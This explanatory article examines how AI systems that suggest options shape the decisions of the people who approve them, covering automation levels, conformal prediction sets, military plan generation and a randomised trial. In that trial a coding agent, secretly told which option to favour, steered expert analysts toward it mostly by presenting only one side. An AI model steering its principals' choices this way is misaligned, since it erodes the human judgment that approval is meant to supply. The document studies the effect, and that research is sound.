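# AI that suggests and people who approve: how the approval step shapes decisions

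## What a suggestion-only system does and what is left to the person

Decision support is the use of software to help a person make a decision that remains theirs. A radiologist reads a scan next to a program's estimate of how suspicious it looks, a loan officer sees a recommended credit limit, and a programmer decides whether to keep a change that a coding assistant has drafted. Many of these programs are suggestion-only systems, which propose one or more options and cannot act until a person chooses. The options on the screen are the option set, the person who chooses is the approver, and the moment when they accept, edit, replace or reject the proposal is the approval step. The arrangement is meant to combine a machine's speed with human responsibility. How well it does so depends largely on how much of the decision is still open when the approver first sees it.

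The distinction between supporting a decision and making one is older than present-day AI. In *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, Scott Morton (1978) based it on the kind of problem. Firms already let computers decide structured problems, such as refinery scheduling and credit checks, because people could write down the data and rules in advance. Support suited "semi-structured" problems, which were too ambiguous to leave entirely to a computer but which managers could handle better with a computer's help than by intuition alone. He used Herbert Simon's three stages of a decision: intelligence (noticing a problem and gathering facts), design (working out possible actions) and choice. In every support system he described, one or two of these stages still needed a manager's judgement.

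He used chess as his example. No program could then challenge a good player, so he imagined one that would supply great moves from past games in the opening, play the endgame by exhaustive search, and only point out obvious moves and pitfalls in the middle game. Programs now outplay every human in all three phases, so the idea that person and program each supply what the other lacks no longer explains why a person should make the final decision in chess. In other fields, the reason may be that the law requires it, or that the person knows something that isn't in the file. The division of labour has also changed, and a suggestion-only system now often does the intelligence and design and leaves the choice to the person.

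### Levels of automation

Engineers usually describe such divisions of labour with a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviewed how people and computers could share control of remote vehicles. Its scale runs from a person who does everything (level 1) to a computer that decides and acts while ignoring the person (level 10). The approval step falls in the middle, where neighbouring levels are easy to confuse.

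| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3: offers options | Lays out all the alternatives, or narrows them to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4: recommends one | Puts forward a single action, which the person must then carry out | Nothing happens |
| 5: acts if approved | Puts forward a single action and carries it out once the person agrees | Nothing happens |
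| 6: acts unless vetoed | Gives the person a limited time to stop an action | The action goes ahead |

The right-hand column shows that suggestion-only systems end at level 5. Up to that level, the process stops if the person is absent or distracted, but at level 6 it goes ahead. Two products can differ in this way even if their screens are nearly identical.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale by dividing the work into four parts: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can pick a different level for each part. A system may therefore gather and analyse data with no human involvement and still be at level 4 for choosing an action, so people who call it "only advisory" are describing just one of the four parts.

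The scale also covers less than its users often suppose. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that the title of the original table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers extended it to whole jobs. The limit matters for current software because one product can operate at different levels in different steps. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers tools for exploring data through charts, describes one program that offers several design alternatives in one module and a single next step in another.

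The same goes for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission for a consequential action. Such an agent only suggests at the steps where it must ask permission and acts on its own in between. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how to keep approvers from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals.

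Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, raises a deeper objection, that a single scale treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. He proposes separate axes for the two so that designers can aim for a high degree of both. The objection seems right for approval, because a level number doesn't show whether the approver can see the evidence, add an option to the list or undo a mistake.

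### One file from arrival to record

Consider an invented case. A benefits officer handles claims for help with rent, and one claimant's bank statement shows two unexplained deposits.

The decision begins before the officer opens the file. Software has compared the bank data with the claimant's declared income, marked a mismatch and placed the case in the officer's queue. These steps determine that there is a question to answer, that it concerns possible undeclared income rather than, say, unmet need, and which facts the file contains. The software therefore starts the activity in the benefits office, whereas on the 1978 scheme only the human could request options, which, as Johnson and colleagues observe, made the human the initiator.

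The system then generates candidate actions from a catalogue of six: do nothing, telephone the claimant, ask for documents, reduce the payment, suspend the payment, or refer the case to fraud investigators. It cannot suggest an action that is missing from the catalogue, such as helping the claimant correct an old declaration, however well that action would fit the case.

A filter removes every action that scores below a threshold, leaving three: ask for documents, reduce, or suspend. Johnson and colleagues doubt that this step belongs so low on the scale, even though it looks like clerical work. Whoever fetches the options holds much of the power if they can also filter them and the recipient has no other way to learn what options existed.

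The system then ranks the options, and the ranking reflects a view of what the office is for. If the score measures only overpayments recovered, suspension may rank first. If it also counts the hardship of a month without rent money, the request for documents may rank above suspension. The officer sees the order but usually not the weights behind it.

The screen shows "Suspend payment" at the top, already selected, with a confidence figure beside it. The other two actions appear below in smaller type, and the bank statement is on a second tab. The designer has decided what the officer reads first and how much effort it takes to check the suggestion.

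The officer then reads and checks. The reference line on the statement might show that both deposits came from a sister repaying a loan, or the officer might remember a phone call that nobody entered in the file. At this stage a person can add something the system lacked, but the length of the queue has already limited the time for this, and the skill it takes can fade when the system does most of the work.

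The officer can then accept the suspension, edit it (by shortening it, for instance), replace it with another action, or reject it. The officer has formal authority to do any of these, but may have less authority in practice. Office rules determine how much effort each choice takes, for example by requiring a written reason for a rejection but not for an acceptance.

After the officer clicks to approve, the system stops the payment and sends a letter with wording and dates that someone set months earlier. It also logs the suspension as approved by the officer at 10:42. If the log leaves out the three discarded actions and the scores, a later auditor will see a human decision but not how the options were narrowed beforehand.

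### Right and wrong suggestions, accepted and rejected

How approval affects the quality of decisions depends on whether the suggestion in each file was right and whether the officer accepted it. Accepting a wrong suggestion is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that approvers reject or correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of right suggestions that they reject.

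Suppose the system handles 1,000 files and gets 50 wrong, and the officers catch 60% of the errors but also reject 4% of the correct suggestions.

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects or corrects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right | 912 | 38 (under-reliance) | 950 |
| Suggestion wrong | 20 (over-reliance) | 30 (errors caught) | 50 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

If the office had carried out every suggestion unread, it would have made 50 errors. The officers' approval step corrects 30 of those but adds 38 new ones, for a total of 58. The officers catch most of the system's mistakes, but right suggestions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so rejecting even a small share of the right ones creates many new errors.

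In general, if *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, approval reduces errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With 5% of suggestions wrong and a catch rate of 60%, the false rejection rate has to stay below about 3.2%. If the software improves and the officers stay the same, approval can start to add errors. These officers would cut errors from 100 to 76 per 1,000 suggestions, but if only 10 suggestions per 1,000 were wrong, they would raise errors from 10 to about 44. Their approval reduces errors only when more than 62.5 suggestions per 1,000 are wrong.

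The calculation counts every wrongly rejected suggestion as leading to a worse decision, though in practice the replacement is often no worse, since two actions may serve a claimant equally well. If fewer than 30 of the 38 wrong rejections lead to a worse decision, approval reduces the total number of errors. The calculation also favours the officers by treating every wrong suggestion they catch as replaced with the right action. It gives all errors equal weight, though a family that loses its rent money suffers more than one that receives a needless letter. An office that cares mainly about wrongful suspensions might reasonably accept 58 milder errors. It would also have to consider the cost of review.

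Managers can't tell any of this from the acceptance rate alone. The officers in the example accept 93.2% of suggestions. An officer who accepted everything without reading it would have a 100% acceptance rate and make fewer errors than they do. Managers can work out a catch rate only if someone independently determines which suggestions were wrong.

So far, the comparison has been with the system acting alone. Many experiments instead compare assisted people with unassisted people, which can make the results look much better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to medical cases both unaided and with the help of a large language model, an AI system that produces text. With the model's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and wrong answers fell from 215 to about 128. This comparison doesn't show whether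 the model would have done better without the physicians, which is the question in the benefits example.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* distinguishes two errors that result from this bias. People make commission errors when they follow a wrong directive despite contrary evidence, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the aid did not announce it. Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges could not. The aid did not announce six of the events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. The aid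 gave wrong directives for six other events, and the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Commission errors count as over-reliance in the table. Omission errors have no cell there because there was no suggestion to accept or reject; in the benefits office, they correspond to files that never enter the queue.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided students. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88, and the students' own review added less than one correct response. They responded correctly to between five and six of the 12 events on which the aid failed, but got about five of the other 88 wrong, some perhaps through slips in a busy task.

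Estimates of automation bias in medicine vary widely. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. When the suggested category was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters falsely presented the suggestions as coming from an AI product, and they made the first ten correct and 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures can't be assumed to hold in a working clinic. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, puts the frequency of automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7%.

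Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount an algorithm's suggestion even where the algorithm does better than the person, often after seeing it make a mistake. It leads to under-reliance, but an approver who rejects a correct suggestion may instead have misread the file or had information that pointed the other way. General distrust also gives little protection against particular errors. Skitka's students believed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed most of the wrong ones. The physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* both rejected correct recommendations and followed incorrect ones, and the balance depended on whether a cited source seemed to support the model's answer. When no cited source supported it, they adopted only 34% of the correct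 recommendations that differed from their own answer and resisted 92% of the incorrect ones. When a citation did seem to support it, they adopted 77% of the correct recommendations and resisted 35% of the incorrect ones.

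## Which options reach the person: one, a ranked list or a filtered set

The benefits officer saw three actions because a filter had removed the other three. The office could also have bought software that shows only the highest-scoring action or lists all six in order of score. With a single recommendation, the officer checks one proposal against the file and, if it looks wrong, has to think of a better action without help. With a ranked list, the officer can compare the alternatives, but the order suggests an answer before they start. A filtered set contains the actions that passed some threshold, often in no particular order, and the officer picks from those.

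The designs differ most when the right option isn't among those shown.

| Design | What the approver has to do | If the right option is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Check one proposal | The approver has to notice the error and think of an alternative |
| Ranked list | Compare several proposals, usually from the top | The approver may settle for the best of the wrong options |
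| Filtered set, other options allowed | Choose from the set or look beyond it | The approver can recover, but only by doubting the whole set |
| Filtered set, no other options allowed | Choose from the set | The decision is bound to be wrong |

Showing more options makes it more likely that the person sees the right one. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave people help from three models, one of which sorted Reddit comments into ten emotions. Its first choice was right for 67.2% of comments, and the right emotion was among its top three for 94.4%. A list of three therefore contained the right answer in 83% of the cases where a single recommendation would have been wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), an evaluation of models for cancer analysis, applies the same measure to filtered sets and calls it the "rescue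 rate". Even when the rescue rate is high, the person still has to pick the right option from the set.

### Building a set by conformal prediction

A list of three options is too long for an easy case and may be too short for a hard one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adjusts the length to the case and guarantees that, on average, the set will contain the right option at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common "split" version, which works with any model that rates how likely each option is.

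1. The office collects calibration cases, say 99 past cases that played no part in training the model and whose right answers it knows.
2. It runs the model on each case and computes a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A probability of 0.80 gives a score of 0.20, and a probability of 0.10 gives 0.90, so high scores mark the cases on which the model did badly.
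3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks one as the threshold. With *n* calibration cases and an accepted error rate *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.90, so the office takes the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For each new case, it computes 1 minus the probability for every option and keeps those that score 0.75 or less. If the model rates four options at 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, their scores are 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90. The first two options form the set.

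With this threshold, an option needs a probability of at least 0.25 to stay in the set. An option rated 0.90 would appear alone, while four options rated 0.25 each would all appear. If the model spread its probability evenly over five options, the set would be empty, so the designer also needs a rule for that case, such as showing everything.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. Suppose we sort the new case and the 99 old ones by the score of the right option. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the cases would not change their joint distribution. In 90 of the positions, the new case's score is no higher than the threshold, so the right option stays in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but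 a poor model produces high calibration scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets longer.

### Limits of the coverage guarantee

The 90% is an average over cases, so it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the benefits office handles 900 claims from employees and 100 from self-employed people. If the sets contain the right action for 95% of the employees and 45% of the self-employed, the overall coverage is 90%. Some methods guarantee coverage for each group, but Hullman and colleagues note that these need more data. For the same reason, an officer can't read the figure as a 90% chance that a particular set contains the right action. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that make this mistake and describe the method as giving "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

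The coverage guarantee is also an average over the sets of calibration cases the office might have collected. With only nine cases, the rule for 90% coverage sets the threshold at the largest of the nine scores, and the formal guarantee is the same as with 99 cases. But about 13% of thresholds set from nine cases would give coverage below 80%, compared with about 0.3% of those set from 99. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that a guarantee that holds for any number of calibration cases may lead inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few.

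Exchangeability fails when the work changes. If the government rewrites the rules on rent support, last year's cases no longer resemble this year's, and the threshold may exclude too many right answers. Some newer methods give more weight to relevant old cases or adjust the threshold as people find errors. Adjusting the threshold works only if someone learns the right answers soon enough.

A system can also achieve high coverage by showing every option. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), which builds diagnosis sets for Parkinsonian disorders, therefore reports coverage alongside the average length of the list and how often it contains all three possible categories. The study also compares the sets that 21 combinations of model and missing data produce for the same patient. Identical sets can still omit the recorded diagnosis, as the study notes, so agreement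 between versions of a system is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

The threshold also stays the same however harmful a mistake would be. In the worked example, the filter removes the option rated 0.10 whether it is a harmless rash or a melanoma. A doctor who saw that probability might still order a test for melanoma, because a late diagnosis does much more harm than an unnecessary test. If the filter has removed the option, the doctor has to think of it unprompted.

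### Sets that people may leave

In a preregistered randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues tested whether conformal sets help people. They recruited 450 online participants, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, and say what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Participants got no help, a fixed list of the model's top three options, or a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list for coverage and told participants the coverage, but didn't reveal the model's ranking or probabilities. Participants could choose an answer that wasn't on the list.

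People with conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people with fixed lists or people without help. Fixed lists clearly improved accuracy over no help on only two tasks. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. When the researchers gave a new group of participants longer conformal sets, averaging 2.77 options instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

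Much of the benefit came from sets with one option, which in practice are single recommendations. A conformal set gives a single recommendation when the model is confident and a list when it isn't, so the approver can partly judge from the length how hard the case is. People did worse with the lengthened sets mainly because fewer of those sets had only one option. For sets of any given length, people did about as well as they had before the sets were lengthened.

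Participants on the emotion task answered from outside the conformal set about 8% of the time. The sets were wrong at roughly the same rate, but participants did not necessarily go outside them in the cases where they were wrong. In the photograph task, the model was bad at certain objects, including bandages, batteries and buckets, and people with its help tended to do worse on these than people without it. Overall, people with conformal sets beat the model's first choice on photographs but not on the two text tasks. On emotions they fell about eight percentage points short of it.

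### Sets that people must choose from

People often choose an option outside the set when they shouldn't, so a designer might consider forbidding it. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared forbidding this with allowing it, using 194,407 answers from 2,751 online participants about 1,200 noisy pictures. Each picture belonged to one of 16 categories, such as cat, truck or oven. In the strict version, participants could choose only from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick any of the remaining categories.

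On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. Across all competitive settings for the filter, people were more accurate under the strict rule than under the lenient one. Under the lenient rule, people consistently gave fewer correct answers from outside the set than wrong answers to pictures whose set contained the correct answer. Those wrong answers include ones chosen from within the set, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much harm the "Other" button did.

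The study also offers a way to decide how narrow the filter should be. The designers try different coverage settings on people and keep the one that gives the most correct answers, rather than fixing coverage at 90% because it sounds safe. Testing each setting separately would take many trials, so they assume that somebody who picks the right category from a long set would also have picked it from any shorter set that contained it. If the shorter set lacks the right category, the person is certain to answer wrongly. From one answer, the designers can then infer what would have happened under at least half of the settings they have yet to try.

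Nobody can check the assumption for an individual, because a person can't answer the same question afresh under two conditions. It did hold on average, as people were more often right with shorter sets that included the correct answer, except on easy pictures.

### How a restricted choice can beat both person and model

When people must choose from the set, their accuracy is the set's coverage multiplied by how often they pick the right option when it is there. Suppose, with invented numbers close to those in the picture study, that the model alone is right 85% of the time and the person alone 76%. If the sets contain the answer 97% of the time and the person picks it in 90% of those cases, the person is right 0.97 × 0.90 = 87.3% of the time, more often than either alone.

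A filtered set helps only if the person and the model make different mistakes. The filter removes wrong options that the person might have chosen, and the person then chooses among the rest better than the model's ranking would. If both confuse cats with dogs, a set containing "cat" and "dog" leaves the person with the choice they are bad at. Cresswell and colleagues found that people and models tended to struggle with the same examples, which limits the gain.

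A better model leaves people even less room to improve on its answers by choosing from a filtered set. The picture study used an image classifier that first appeared in the mid-2010s. If a current model were right 98% of the time by itself and its sets included the right answer 99.5% of the time, people would have to choose correctly from more than 98.4% of the sets that included it to do better than the model alone.

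Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, extended the idea to decisions that build on one another. They had 1,600 people each play ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At every step the player chose one burning tile to put out, while the fire spread at random to neighbouring tiles. An AI agent rated each burning tile, and the system faded out any rated too far below the best one, which players then couldn't select.

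The designers could set the permitted gap from 0, which left essentially only the agent's first choice, to 1, which left every burning tile available. Players did best with a gap of about 0.1. At that setting, their average reward, which counts each tile that catches fire as a loss, was 29.65% higher than that of people playing without help and 2.31% higher than the agent's.

Letting the agent play alone could therefore have produced nearly all of the improvement over unaided people. The extra 2.31% shows that the players contributed something, but the researchers chose the best setting using the same games they used for the comparison, which may exaggerate the small margin. They also describe the game as a toy and recommend tests on real tasks. The study had no group that could override the filter, so it can't show whether the restriction was necessary.

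### What the restriction takes away

When a set omits the right option and the approver can't choose anything outside it, the catch rate for that case is zero. An officer who remembers that the deposits came from a sister can't act on it if the only buttons are "reduce" and "suspend". With a set of one, the person has nothing to decide and just clicks. Whether the law would treat that click as a human decision is a separate question.

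*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines counterfactual harm as a case where a person who would have been right without the system is wrong with it. If shortening a set never makes people less accurate as long as it still contains the right answer, this harm occurs exactly when the person would have been right alone and the set leaves the right answer out. A designer can then estimate the harm before anyone uses the system by collecting unaided answers and counting how many of the correct ones the sets would have left out.

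They did this with 32,431 unaided answers about noisy pictures and five different classifiers. Every filter that removed options caused some harm, and the filters with the highest average accuracy weren't the least harmful. When the researchers capped harm at 1% of cases, the most accurate settings exceeded the cap. Like the error count in the benefits example, their measure treats all wrong answers as equally bad.

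A filter can improve overall accuracy and still harm some people, because the people it helps aren't the people it hurts. Suppose it corrects 120 decisions in a thousand and makes 15 others wrong. That is a net gain of 105 correct decisions, but the approver would have decided those 15 claimants' or patients' cases correctly without the filter. An organisation could accept that trade-off for sorting photographs and reject it for stopping someone's rent money.

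The online participants in these experiments also could add little beyond what they saw in the pictures. Professional approvers may have spoken to the patient or visited the claimant, and Hullman and colleagues point out that a model's probabilities can't account for information the model never received. The more of this information approvers have, the more a strict filter hurts their decisions. The finding that people do better when they can't choose outside the set is therefore good evidence for labelling pictures but much weaker evidence for medicine or public administration.

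For teams of approvers, *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) proposes choosing, for each case, the experts who would be inclined to pick an option from the set even without seeing it. This should raise accuracy when the set contains the right answer, but it may exclude an expert who would have noticed that the answer was missing.

### Ranked lists of diagnoses

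Doctors already work with lists, because a patient's symptoms usually fit more than one disease. A program that suggests several diagnoses can remind a doctor of a condition they haven't seen for years. Straitouri and colleagues cite a 2021 study of a Google tool that suggests skin conditions from photographs and patient histories. In that study, physicians and nurses improved their diagnosis in one of every eight to ten cases.

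*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a trial in which each physician first diagnosed five cases unaided. The physicians then reassessed the same cases, one group using the internet and the other using the internet plus a language model called RaDaR. The main measure was the share of cases with a correct final diagnosis, and the researchers also recorded the time per case. Two reviewers graded the answers without knowing which help each physician had received, and they counted a "closely related" diagnosis as correct.

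This design can show whether access to the model helps, but not whether a list helps more than a single answer. Testing that would require both groups to use the same model in different formats. The final diagnosis also doesn't show why a physician failed. The right disease might have been missing from the model's suggestions, or the physician might have read it and passed over it. The remedy for the first problem is a longer list or a better model, and the remedy for the second is a better way of presenting the options.

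### Order, length and time

The order of a list is informative if the model is good, because its first option then deserves more trust than its fifth. But order also affects which options people consider. Those who start at the top and stop at the first plausible option will accept many wrong first options, and for them the list is little better than a single recommendation. Marking one option as recommended may have a similar effect.

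Cresswell and colleagues hid the order of the options, and the results of their emotion task suggest that this can lower accuracy. People who saw three unordered options were right 55.4% of the time. They would have scored about 67% if they had known which option the model ranked first and always chosen it. Seeing the order would therefore have gained nearly 12 points for a participant with nothing to add to the model, which agrees with Hullman and colleagues' argument that such a person does best with accurate probabilities. The order could distract a participant who has better information than the model.

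An experiment on order effects would show everyone the same options, ranked for some people and in random order for others. If the model's top-ranked option was wrong and people still chose it more often in the ranked version, the difference would measure the over-reliance that ranking causes. Researchers would have to weigh that against the gain in correct choices when the top-ranked option was right. The picture and text experiments change which options people see or whether they may choose an option outside the set, so they don't isolate the effects of order.

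*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) notes that its prediction sets became much longer for images that were hard for the model, so approvers have the most to read when the model is least useful. A long set may still help someone who has no idea what the image shows, but others can end up reading a dozen options to confirm an answer they already had.

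Hullman and colleagues describe two ways in which people use a set of options, and how much a long set hinders them depends on which they use. In image labelling, some participants formed their own answer first and then checked whether the set contained it. Others started from the set and considered only the options in it. If the set doesn't contain their answer, people in the first group learn that one of the two is wrong, a warning that people in the second group don't get.

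Comparing options may be easier than judging one in isolation. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 people give feedback on text summaries and colour-corrected images through six interfaces, which showed single items, pairs or longer lists. They recommend lists, because people are poor at absolute ratings and a list reveals more about their preferences, but warn that more items mean more work. The study measured people's tastes, which have no wrong answers, so it provides little evidence about catching errors.

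Lists don't reliably save time either. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, conformal sets made people clearly faster only on the task with names from Wikipedia. On the emotion task, people without help were fastest. The time spent reading suggestions can cancel out the time a shortlist saves.

### Plans for approval in the US Air Force exercises

The imbalance between producing options and checking them is greatest in DASH, a series of US Air Force exercises in which software companies built tools to draft "courses of action" for military planners, which are plans that specify, for example, which aircraft attack which target with which weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second exercise staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Major General Robert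 Claude told reporters that not all of the AI plans were viable. Their errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was on par with people in accuracy. It also reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need 50 hours to read them. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70% of the time before any possible correction. At that rate, 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid.

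All 300 plans can be bad for the same reason, even though they are unlikely to all be bad by chance. A program that ignores the weather when it chooses a sensor may do so in every plan, and the long list would then give the officer a false sense of having seen the alternatives. Ten plans based on different assumptions would be more useful than 300 variants of one plan.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, reports that in the third exercise the best of several tools generated plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the standard. The conditions were hard on the human planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately chose problems outside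 the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned and reformatted all the briefing data beforehand.

Both sets of figures measure how well people and software write plans, but not how often the officers who approve those plans would catch flaws. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third exercise, described some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. For plans like these, the approver has to find and fix the remaining 20%, and a longer list of drafts with the same gap would not make that easier.

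## How a favoured option steers the choice

The picture and forest-fire experiments changed which options people could choose. A system can also leave every option open but make one much more likely to be chosen. The benefits office's screen may do this by preselecting "Suspend payment" and displaying it most prominently. The software could also add a paragraph presenting two unexplained deposits as grounds for suspension.

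Preselection draws on default effects, people's tendency to end up with whatever option applies if they do nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked online participants whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they counted as donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors, and when they had to choose with nothing preselected, 79% agreed. Keeping a default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read it as advice from whoever set it, or feel that giving it up is a loss. A preselected action on an approval screen is a weaker default because the approver still has to click, but clicking takes the same effort whether or not they have read the file.

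Prominence affects what people consider first. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how an early figure or proposal tends to become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience anchored on manipulated prices in property listings as heavily as undergraduates did.

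AI agents that work through conversation may have no buttons to preselect, so they favour an option mainly by recommending it and giving reasons. This is harder to tell apart from ordinary help, because people consult an adviser partly to hear reasons. To measure the steering, researchers need to know what people would have chosen if the same adviser had argued for the other side.

### The judgement-calls trial

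Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about AI agents as being that experts still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). Their 50 participants were causal-inference practitioners, analysts who estimate from data what difference a policy or treatment made. The participants worked with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, the AI company that published the study.

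Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. The cooperative had to decide whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, and the analysts had to submit an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

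The agent helped with the analysis, but the participant had to make five decisions. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the two options for each, and a competent analyst could defend either.

| Decision | The two options | What the choice affects |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | Whether a farm that spends more to grow more counts as more productive |
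| Comparison method | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | Whether the analyst compares farms' results after adjusting for known differences, or compares how much they changed over time |
| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms | Whose benefit the estimate describes |
| Weighting | By production, or per farm | Whether large farms count for more |
| Recommendation | Roll out, or discontinue | What the board hears |

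Such choices can reverse the answer. In an invented example, one large farm grows half of the cooperative's crop and gains nothing from the service, while nine small farms share the other half and gain 5% each. The average gain is 4.5% per farm but 2.5% when weighted by production. Only the first figure clears the board's threshold, though neither analyst has made a mistake.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent received that option in a hidden instruction. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the instruction also required the agent to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants knew about or suspected the coin flip.

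### How far the agent moved people

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. *Anthropic advierte sobre la influencia de los agentes* (2026), a Spanish-language report from RedUSERS, shows that the figure ranged only from 81% to 92% across the decisions.

The researchers' main measure compares participants' choices under the two results of the coin flip. About 86% choose option A when the agent favours it, and about 14% choose A when the agent favours B, a difference of 72 percentage points. Assuming that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined about 72% of these choices. In the other 28%, the participant would have chosen the same option whatever the agent argued, and that option matched the one the agent favoured about half the time.

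The agent often faced no opposing view. KIberblick reports that it stated its side first on 77% of decisions, and that on 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent didn't deceive anyone, but it seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. The researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

The agent also swayed people who had already taken a side. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, and Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 53 percentage points. This estimate probably rests on a minority of the decisions, because the agent usually gave its view before the person did. Still, of all the results, this one is the hardest to explain as people relying on the agent because they had no view of their own.

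The lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 points (p = 0.069). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, is roughly −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be zero or large. The lean also appeared to make participants 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.110).

The recommendation still depended heavily on the agent. By the time participants reached it, they had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less to argue about, but that estimate depended on choices the agent had largely settled. The leans on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 72-point effect, but it suggests that an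 approver can check that a recommendation follows from the estimate and still miss most of the agent's influence.

### How participants explained their choices

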